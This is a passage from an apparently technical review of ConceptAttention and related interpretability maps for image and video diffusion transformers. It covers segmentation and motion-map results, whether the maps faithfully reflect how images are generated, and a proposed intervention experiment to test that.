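The Step1X-Edit version led RefAM by 6 to 7 points of oIoU, but by less than half a point of mIoU on RefCOCO. Without the rewriting tool, its mIoU on RefCOCO was 55.8%, below RefAM's. The tool also receives the photograph, so it may help identify the object. Rewriting the phrases improved HybridGL too, but Step1X-Edit still clearly beat it.

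Most of the improvement over a plain weight map came from the attention between patches. On RefCOCO, the summed weights alone reached an oIoU of 33.0%. Using the attention between patches to spread these weights raised it to 49.6%, and the prototypes made from attention outputs raised it to 53.9%.

Weights from the single-stream blocks worked much better than weights from the dual-stream blocks, and the best outputs came from about two-thirds of the way through the model. This is a reason to try continuing concept tokens into the single-stream blocks, although editing models may differ from FLUX.1 in this respect.

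The method still has trouble with relations. In a sample of 1,000 descriptions from each benchmark, oIoU was 4 to 7 points lower for descriptions that depended on spatial relations. The model sometimes marked every zebra instead of the one described. The drop was larger for objects with thin parts, at 11 to 16 points, which He and colleagues attribute mainly to the coarse patch grid.

### ConceptAttention on video

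Helbling and colleagues write in their ICML abstract that ConceptAttention "seamlessly generalizes to video generation". Their evidence is a set of example maps from CogVideoX, a text-to-video MM-DiT. They averaged these maps over the frames and judged them by eye.

Averaging a video's maps over its frames hides movement. Suppose a dog crosses three patches in three frames, and each frame's map has a value of 0.9 at the dog's patch and 0.1 at the other two. The average is 0.37 for all three patches, so it shows the dog's path but not where the dog was in each frame. Keeping a separate map for each frame would solve this, and is possible because the model has separate patches for each frame. But these maps still might not distinguish "running" from "dog".

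### GramCol makes one map per frame

Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *I’m a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, developed a method called GramCol for this purpose. It adds concept tokens in the same way as ConceptAttention, but replaces the word with a matching image patch:

1. In each attention head and each frame, find the patch whose query has the highest dot product with the concept's key.
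2. Take the dot product of that patch's attention output with the outputs of the other patches.
3. Average the resulting maps over the chosen heads, layers and denoising steps.

Suppose the best match for "walking" is a patch on a man's leg with the output (2, 0). Every other patch is scored by the dot product of its output with this one, so a patch on his chest with the output (1.5, 0.5) scores 3, and a patch of pavement with (0, 1) scores 0. The program chooses a new patch in the next frame, so the map can follow the man. The name comes from the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of patches. The map uses one column of this table.

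The first step uses the direction from patch to word, but the program calculates these dot products separately, so the concept tokens still don't affect the video. On videos with labelled objects, the chosen patch was on the right object 95% of the time.

Comparing patches with each other also avoids a problem that comes from comparing them with words. The supplement to *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* shows that ConceptAttention gives the matching region large negative scores in some attention heads of CogVideoX-5B, though these heads have little effect on the overall map.

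GramCol works without a softmax over concepts, so it can map a word on its own, and the same patch can be bright for both "leg" and "walking". But like ConceptAttention, it probably also highlights things that look similar to the concept. It also always selects a patch, even in a frame where nobody is walking.

### Choosing heads that respond to motion

For action words, Jun and colleagues use only the attention heads whose outputs differ most between frames. They call the result an interpretable motion-attentive map (IMAP). The selection treats each frame as a cluster of patch outputs and calculates the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the variation between clusters with the variation inside them:

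CHI = [B / (F − 1)] / [W / (P − F)]

B is the variation between frames, W the variation within frames, F the number of frames and P the total number of patches.

Suppose a video has two frames of two patches each, and a head outputs a single number for each patch. If a head gives 1 and 2 in the first frame and 5 and 6 in the second, B is 16, W is 1 and the index is 32. If another head gives 1 and 5 in the first frame and 2 and 6 in the second, B is 1, W is 16 and the index is 0.125. The method keeps the five heads with the highest index in each layer.

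In a sample of 1,500 maps from single heads in CogVideoX-2B, the index had a correlation of 0.60 with the quality of the motion map. The index is an indirect measure, because lighting changes can also make frames differ. It also doesn't depend on the word, so "walking" and "jumping" use the same heads for the same clip. If one person walks while another jumps, only the choice of patch can distinguish the two actions.

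Jun and colleagues use the second-largest eigenvalue of the attention table to choose layers, the same measure that Erel and colleagues used for heads. On CogVideoX-5B, they keep 21 of 42 layers. They also leave out the earliest denoising steps, where the supplement shows watermark-like shapes that are not in the video. Unlike the editing models, CogVideoX has no clean copy of the picture to use at those steps.

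### How well the motion maps did

The test used 504 real clips of 49 frames each, all filmed with a static camera, and one motion word per clip. OpenAI's language model o3-pro scored each map on five criteria: where the motion is, when it happens, relevance to the word, how specific the map is, and how well it follows the object's outline. These are the scores on CogVideoX-5B, where higher is better:

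| Method | Where | When | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cross-attention | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| ConceptAttention without softmax | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ConceptAttention | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| GramCol, all layers and heads | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| GramCol, chosen layers | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| GramCol, chosen heads | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| IMAP (chosen layers and heads) | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

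IMAP did best, but GramCol alone scored below ConceptAttention with its usual softmax. IMAP's lead depends on choosing both layers and heads. That choice uses only the model's attention weights and patch outputs, so ConceptAttention could use the same layers and heads. Testing this would show how much GramCol itself contributes.

IMAP also led on HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX-2B, averaging 0.55 and 0.54, while ConceptAttention averaged 0.36 on both. ConceptAttention's scores on these two models are identical on all five criteria, which suggests a copying error, so the comparison on CogVideoX-5B is more reliable.

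Some of the test words describe a posture rather than a movement. For example, the only motion word listed for one clip of a man doing Tai Chi is "standing". A map that covered the man in every frame would fit this word well without detecting any motion. A harder test would show one person walking and another sitting, and check whether the map for "walking" marks only the first person, and only while they walk.

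Jun and colleagues also tested object names on VSPW, a set of 343 videos with 124 classes and hand-drawn masks. On CogVideoX-5B, GramCol reached an mIoU of 28.9%, compared with 25.0% for ConceptAttention and 16.8% for raw cross-attention. All three methods received a list of concepts for each video. VidSegDiff, a specialised method that also needs no training on masks, reached 60.6%, although its evaluation matches regions to the true labels in the first frame.

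ConceptAttention was more consistent over time than GramCol, scoring 80.4% against 75.2% on a measure covering eight frames. This is possibly because ConceptAttention uses the same concept vector for the whole clip, whereas GramCol chooses a new patch in every frame, and a single bad choice can change the labels.

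## Do the maps explain how the image was generated?

Nobody has yet shown that concept maps explain how the image was generated. Published tests show that the maps are often plausible, meaning they match what people see in the image. A map is faithful only if it reflects what the model used to produce the image, and testing that requires changing something inside the generator.

Helbling and colleagues write that their maps shed light on how a diffusion model "sees" an image. For a map of the word "dog", that could mean any of three claims:

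1. The vectors of the dog patches contain information that marks them as dog.
2. The generator uses this information to draw the dog.
3. The picture contains a dog because the prompt contains the word "dog".

Each claim can be true without the next. When FLUX.1 processes a photograph, its vectors can contain information about a dog in the photograph even though the model isn't generating an image. If the prompt is "a shepherd with his sheep", the generator may add a dog and use information about it even though the prompt doesn't mention one.

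### What segmentation scores can support

Segmentation scores are good evidence that the vectors contain information about where objects are in the image. ConceptAttention has no trained weights of its own, so it can't have learned to outline dogs from examples. If comparing two vectors separates the dog from the grass, the difference must already be in the vectors.

The scores come from noised photographs that the generator did not produce, so they aren't evidence that it uses this information, and they can't show what a prompt word does during generation.

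A better score doesn't always mean a more faithful map. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for explaining vision-language models, compares its maps with human attention but warns that this can penalise a map for following the model's mistakes or for finding valid cues that people overlook. Suppose the generator uses a lead and a shadow to determine where the dog stands. A faithful map would mark both and score lower as a result. Refinements that clean up the masks could therefore make maps less faithful. MAVISEG, for example, shares scores between patches, which mixes what the generator computed at one patch with what it computed at others.

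*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats segmentation results only as evidence of correlation. To test for causes, it changes the model's internal vectors to make a chosen object appear in only one quarter of the picture.

The claim about the prompt word has the least support. Concept tokens cannot affect the picture, and words absent from the prompt also get maps. Even if the prompt contains "dog", the concept token is a separate copy of the word, and the method would make its map the same way if the prompt said "poodle" instead. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* counts ConceptAttention among attribution methods, which it defines as measuring how variables influence a model's behaviour, but a concept token influences only the maps.

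### The best argument for the maps

A concept token can measure something real without affecting the image, just as a thermometer can measure a room's temperature without changing it. Its value depends on what it measures, and there are two reasons to take the measurement seriously.

Each score is computed partly from an image patch's attention output. The model also uses this output to generate the image, passing it through the projection matrix and the gate to later blocks.

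Second, the concept vector passes through the same text weights as the prompt. A classifier trained on the patches could pick up information that the generator ignores. ConceptAttention is less able to do this, because it compares the patches with a vector that the generator's weights produced.

Some evidence also suggests that the blocks themselves matter. *TexTailor* (2026) removed blocks one at a time from SD3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. In FLUX.1-dev, removing block 18 caused a significant drop in performance. If the numbering starts at zero, this is the last dual-stream block and one of those that ConceptAttention uses. However, removing a block removes everything it does, so the result can't show whether the block's information about a particular concept matters.

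The argument's weak point is that the generator never calculates the dot product between a patch's output and a concept's output. Suppose a patch has the output (3, 1) and "dog" has (1, 0), so the score is 3. If the projection matrix multiplies the first number by 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged, the block passes on (0.03, 1). The patch is bright on the map because of its first number, but almost none of that number reaches the next block.

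A researcher could easily check this by multiplying the concept directions in each block by the image projection and the gate, and seeing whether they shrink more than random directions do. Strong shrinkage would count against the map, while little shrinkage would show that later blocks receive the information, though not that they use it.

### What carries over from the dispute about attention

Researchers had a similar argument about attention weights in language models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers and found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the weights cannot be changed independently, because the model computes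 them with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, and that a fair alternative would have to come from a trained model. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

The objection about replaceable weights is weaker for the image half of an output map. Suppose two dog patches have the same value vector, and a third patch gives them attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the two weights would change a weight map but not the third patch's attention output, so its score on the output map would stay the same.

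The objection is stronger for the concept half than it was for text classifiers. A researcher could make the "dog" token attend only to grass, so that its map highlighted the grass, and the generator would still produce exactly the same picture. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies, because the token's attention comes from learned text weights and isn't chosen by hand. That makes the map less arbitrary, but it doesn't connect the map to how the picture was generated.

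They also compared learned attention with uniform attention, which is a useful baseline here too. If every concept token gave equal weight to all patches and concepts, all the words would have the same output in a given block. Without the softmax over concepts, the words would also have the same map, and that map's score would measure how much of the accuracy comes from objects that simply stand out.

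### Randomized weights and impossibility results

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested explanation methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. Some methods produced almost the same maps afterwards, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned.

Helbling and colleagues report no such test. It would be useful because a random matrix roughly preserves which vectors are similar, so two patches with similar colours and textures would still have similar values in an untrained block. If a concept token with random weights happened to attend mostly to a dog patch, its map could outline much of the dog.

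One-way attention allows a cleaner version of the test. A researcher could randomize only the weights that process the concept tokens and leave those for the prompt and the image unchanged. The generated image would stay the same, so any change in the maps would come from the randomized weights. If the maps still outlined objects but the outlines no longer matched the words, then the image side would group the patches, and the concept-token weights would only determine which word each group matches.

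*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) applies less directly. It covers methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which divide a model's output among its inputs so that the parts add up to the whole. The paper proves that for sufficiently flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to changes in the input.

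ConceptAttention's shares add up to one over the listed words, not to a change in the picture, so the theorem doesn't cover the method. But its maps aren't guaranteed to predict the effect of a change either. Bilodeau and colleagues advise choosing a specific question about the model's behaviour and answering it by running the model under changed conditions, and that advice still applies here.

### Interventions on diffusion transformers

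As of December 2026, no published study seems to have removed a concept token's direction from the patches that its map marks. One reason may be a lack of ready-made tools. According to *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying image generators, diffusion models lack a general framework for causal analysis comparable to the mature tools for language models. However, several studies have changed nearby parts of MM-DiTs.

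The closest in location is by Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*. Yanardag is also an author of the ConceptAttention paper. FluxSpace edits the attention outputs of image patches in the dual-stream blocks of FLUX.1-dev, which are the same kind of vector that the maps use. To add eyeglasses to a portrait, it computes each patch's output three times, with the original prompt, with the word "eyeglasses" and with empty text. It takes the "eyeglasses" output, removes the part that points in the same direction as the empty-text output, and adds the rest to the original:

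o ← o + λ(o_e − proj(o_e))

Here o_e is the output with the edit word, proj(o_e) is the part it shares with the empty-text output, and λ sets the strength. On 60 images, the edited portraits stayed close to the originals, with an image similarity of 0.94 for eyeglasses and 0.90 for smiles. Fifty participants rated the edits 4.19 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 to 3.34 for four other methods.

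FluxSpace shows that changing the attention outputs can change particular things in the picture. This makes it more plausible that concept maps measure something the generator uses, but it doesn't test the maps themselves, because the added direction comes from patches that have attended to the edit word, not from a concept token, and the optional mask comes from attention weights. Adding a direction also shows only that the generator responds to it, not that the generator relied on it before the edit.

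*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew et al., 2026) examines prompts with several objects, some of which FLUX.1-dev often leaves out. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict from a prompt word's key vectors whether its object would appear in the finished image. The classifier for the best attention head was 91% accurate. They then took the direction from "present" to "missing" in the 300 best heads and shifted the word's keys along it during the first half of generation.

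One might expect a push towards "missing" to remove objects, but it made more of them appear:

| Change to the keys | Two objects | Four objects | Six objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| towards "missing" | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| towards "present" | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| random direction | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The numbers are accuracies on GenEval-style prompts for photographs of listed objects. The generator apparently draws an object when it receives a signal that the object is missing. A direction can therefore predict an object's presence well and still have the opposite effect when someone changes it. If the same were true of a concept map, weakening the "dog" signal inside the network could produce more dogs.

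For six objects, the random direction produced more than half of the improvement. Without this control, the learned direction would have looked about twice as important as it was.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also intervened on the text side in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*. They first added random noise to one block of SD3.5 at a time. In their examples, noise in early blocks ruined the whole picture, noise in middle blocks changed the main subject, such as a celebrity's face, and noise in late blocks changed small details. They then built a vector from the difference between an unwanted concept and a safe one in a middle block, and added it to the text tokens in the early and middle blocks. On FLUX.1, a celebrity detector's score fell from 0.613 to 0.014, while the match between unrelated pictures and their captions fell only from 0.319 to 0.310.

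So the text representations in these models strongly affect what the models draw. But the experiment did not involve concept tokens or target particular patches.

Another test would be to use concept maps to guide editing. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) comes close, because it locates the unwanted concept and then suppresses it in that region. It cites ConceptAttention but gets its regions from example texts and images. Even an edit that used the maps would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because any accurate outline of the object could guide the edit equally well.

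### What a direct test looks like

The closest work to the missing experiment uses generators with separate cross-attention layers. In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of prompts such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird) with the same random seed. They averaged the cross-attention outputs over patches and over 50 pairs, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for "Snoopy".

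The dot product of this direction with each patch's output gives a heat map, much like a concept map without the softmax. In an example from SDXL, the patches that became Snoopy were already bright at the first denoising step, while pictures of Pikachu and a dog stayed dark. CASteer then changes the outputs in proportion to this score:

o ← o − β(o · s)s

Here s is the concept's direction, scaled to length one, and β is the strength. On SDXL, the CLIP score between pictures and the word "Snoopy" fell from 74.3 to 48.7. For dogs, the score with the word "dog" stayed at about 66. For Mickey Mouse, which is more like Snoopy, the score fell from 73.1 to 68.5.

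This is good evidence that a score of this kind can measure something the generator uses. But the main experiments set the strength β to 2, which does more than remove the concept. If a patch's output is (3, 1) and s is (1, 0), a strength of 1 gives (0, 1), which removes the Snoopy component, while a strength of 2 gives (−3, 1), which reverses it. Gaintseva and colleagues found that strengths below 2 suppressed the concept less, so part of the effect may come from reversing the component rather than removing it.

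The result also doesn't transfer directly to FLUX.1. In a cross-attention layer, all the values come from the prompt, so the intervention removes part of what the prompt contributes. In an MM-DiT such as FLUX.1, a patch's attention output also contains values from thousands of other patches, so removing a direction could erase colour or texture unrelated to the word.

In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2025) ranked the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by how often each one responded most strongly to a concept such as materials or animals. They tested the ranking by reversing the heads' effects one after another, multiplying their attention maps by −2. In one example, a copper object lost its copper look after they had changed the 11 most relevant heads. When they started with the least relevant heads,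 the copper remained visible until they had changed 71. They also compared the ranking with a random order.

The same idea would work for patches, starting with either the brightest or the darkest on the map. If the order made no difference, the map would not show where the generator uses the concept.

Bae and colleagues removed the components linked to a concept from the value part of attention, which tests whether the generator needs them. They also generated pictures with only those components, which tests whether they are enough to produce the concept. For neon light, this produced glowing outlines without the rest of the scene. They found that removing more than 30% of the components could damage the whole picture.

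Such damage is the main danger in all these experiments, because a ruined image also lacks the target concept. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024), tripling the strength of the components that suppress chain saws reduced accuracy for chain saws to zero, but accuracy for the other classes also fell to 6.7%. Knocking out components instead reduced accuracy for chain saws to 0.2% and left the other classes at 71.9%, so only the knockout gives much evidence about chain saws in particular.

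Changing attention at random locations can do similar harm. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) compared intervening on its selected 5% of attention locations with intervening on a random 5%. The random intervention reduced the target concept only slightly, but the score for how well the background matched the prompt fell from 0.312 to 0.264.

### Deleting the word

One way to test whether the word "dog" caused the dog in an image is to delete the word from the prompt and generate again from the same noise. A single pair of images shows little, because even a minor change to the input can produce a very different picture, as Tang and colleagues found. Comparing the pair pixel by pixel shows even less. It is more useful to measure how often a dog appears with and without the word, over many prompts and seeds.

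The word also influences the image through both the text tokens and the CLIP vector for the whole prompt. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) had to intervene on both in SD3.5 and FLUX to suppress a concept effectively. If a researcher hides only the token "dog" from the image patches, the CLIP vector still encodes the dog, and the T5 vectors for the other words do too, to some extent.

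A model can generate an object that the prompt doesn't name. Gaintseva and colleagues used the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland", which produces Mickey Mouse without naming him. A concept map for "Mickey" could mark him correctly in that picture, but it would not show which words in the prompt produced him.

The strongest evidence about single words comes from Baek and colleagues, who took 100 pictures in which FLUX.1-dev had left out an object and applied their change to one word at a time. Changing the missing object's word brought the object back in 70 cases, while changing the words for objects already present did so in only 14. So the representation of a single prompt word can decide whether its object appears. This supports the claim about prompt words for the generator in general, but a concept map doesn't measure this effect.

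### An experiment that would separate the claims

A decisive experiment would change exactly the quantity the map measures at the locations it marks, and compare the effect with that of equally large changes at other locations. It could use FLUX.1 schnell and 300 prompts that each name two objects, such as "a photo of a dog and a bicycle".

The first choice is which direction to remove. The obvious candidate, the concept's attention output, consists mostly of patch values, so it also contains general image content. If its cosine similarity with a patch's output is 0.8, removing it shortens the patch's vector by 40%, which might destroy the dog whether or not the map is faithful.

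The difference between concepts is a better direction to remove, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The direction for "dog" would be its output minus the average output of the other listed words, scaled to length one. In the earlier example, the outputs were (2, 0) for "dog", (0, 2) for "grass" and (−1, 3) for "sky", so the direction is (0.71, −0.71). Removing it changes the patch's output from (1.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), which scores 2 for all three words. The share for "dog" falls from 0.84 to 0.33, while most of the patch's content stays.

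The procedure would be:

1. Generate each picture normally, and store the concept map and the concept outputs from the last ten dual-stream blocks at every step.
2. Generate it again from the same noise. In those blocks, remove the "dog" direction from the 10% of patches that score highest on the stored map, before the projection.
3. Repeat the second step with each control.
4. Count how often the dog and the bicycle appear, and check the quality of the rest of the picture. As Baek and colleagues did when labelling their data, count only cases in which two separate recognition models agree.

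The strength should be 1, so that the experiment removes the direction without reversing it. Six controls are necessary:

- A random direction in the same patches, with a change of the same length. Simply removing a random direction would be too weak a control, because in 3,072 dimensions it would hardly change the vector.
- The direction for "bicycle" in the same patches, again with a change of the same length.
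- The "dog" direction in an equal number of low-scoring patches, with changes of the same length.
- The "dog" direction in the patches inside an outline that SAM draws on the finished picture.
- A direction made from pairs of prompts with and without "dog", as in CASteer, in the same patches as the main test.
- The prompt without "dog", in both T5 and CLIP.

With the original and the main test, this makes eight versions of each picture, or 2,400 in total. Generating them takes little compute because the model generates each picture in only four steps.

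| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The dog disappears far more often in the main test than with the random direction, the "bicycle" direction or the low-scoring patches, and the bicycle stays | The generator uses the information that the map measures, in the places it marks |
| The random direction removes the dog as often | The change damages the patches, so the result says nothing about the map |
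| The "bicycle" direction removes the dog as often | The direction is not specific to the word |
| Changing low-scoring patches removes the dog as often | The direction matters, but the map doesn't show where |
| The prompt-pair direction removes the dog, but the map's direction doesn't | The generator uses information about dogs in these patches, but the map measures something else |
| Neither direction removes the dog | The test is inconclusive |
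| The dog stays when the prompt no longer names it | The word was not necessary for the dog |

The test could be inconclusive because FLUX.1 has 38 single-stream blocks after the last change, and these can restore the dog from the prompt or from neighbouring patches. Computing a new map at the next sampling step would help check this. If the scores for "dog" have recovered, the change should extend to the later blocks.

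Comparing the map with the SAM outline tests whether the map does more than describe the finished picture. Only the patches where they differ are informative. Suppose the map marks a shadow beside the dog but misses the dog's tail. We can remove the direction from the shadow patches and, in a separate run, from an equal number of tail patches. If removing it from the shadow affects the dog more, the map shows something about how the generator works that the outline doesn't. If removing it from the tail has the larger effect, the outline is a better guide than the map to how the generator works.

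The effect of removing "dog" from the prompt also gives a scale for the main result. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) divides the effect of an internal change by the effect of the real concept being present, and reports ratios above 0.85 for most categories in six models. Suppose dogs appear in 95% of the original pictures, 5% of those made without the word, and 25% of those made in the main test. Removing the word lowers the rate by 90 points and the main test lowers it by 70, so the ratio is 70/90, or 0.78. If dogs still appear in 90% of the pictures made with the random direction, its ratio is 5/90, or 0.06.

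A second set of prompts, such as "a shepherd with his sheep", should produce dogs without naming them. If removing the "dog" direction also removed these dogs, the generator would be using the information that the map measures even when the word "dog" isn't in the prompt. The map would then be faithful to how the generator draws a dog, but it still wouldn't show why the picture has one.
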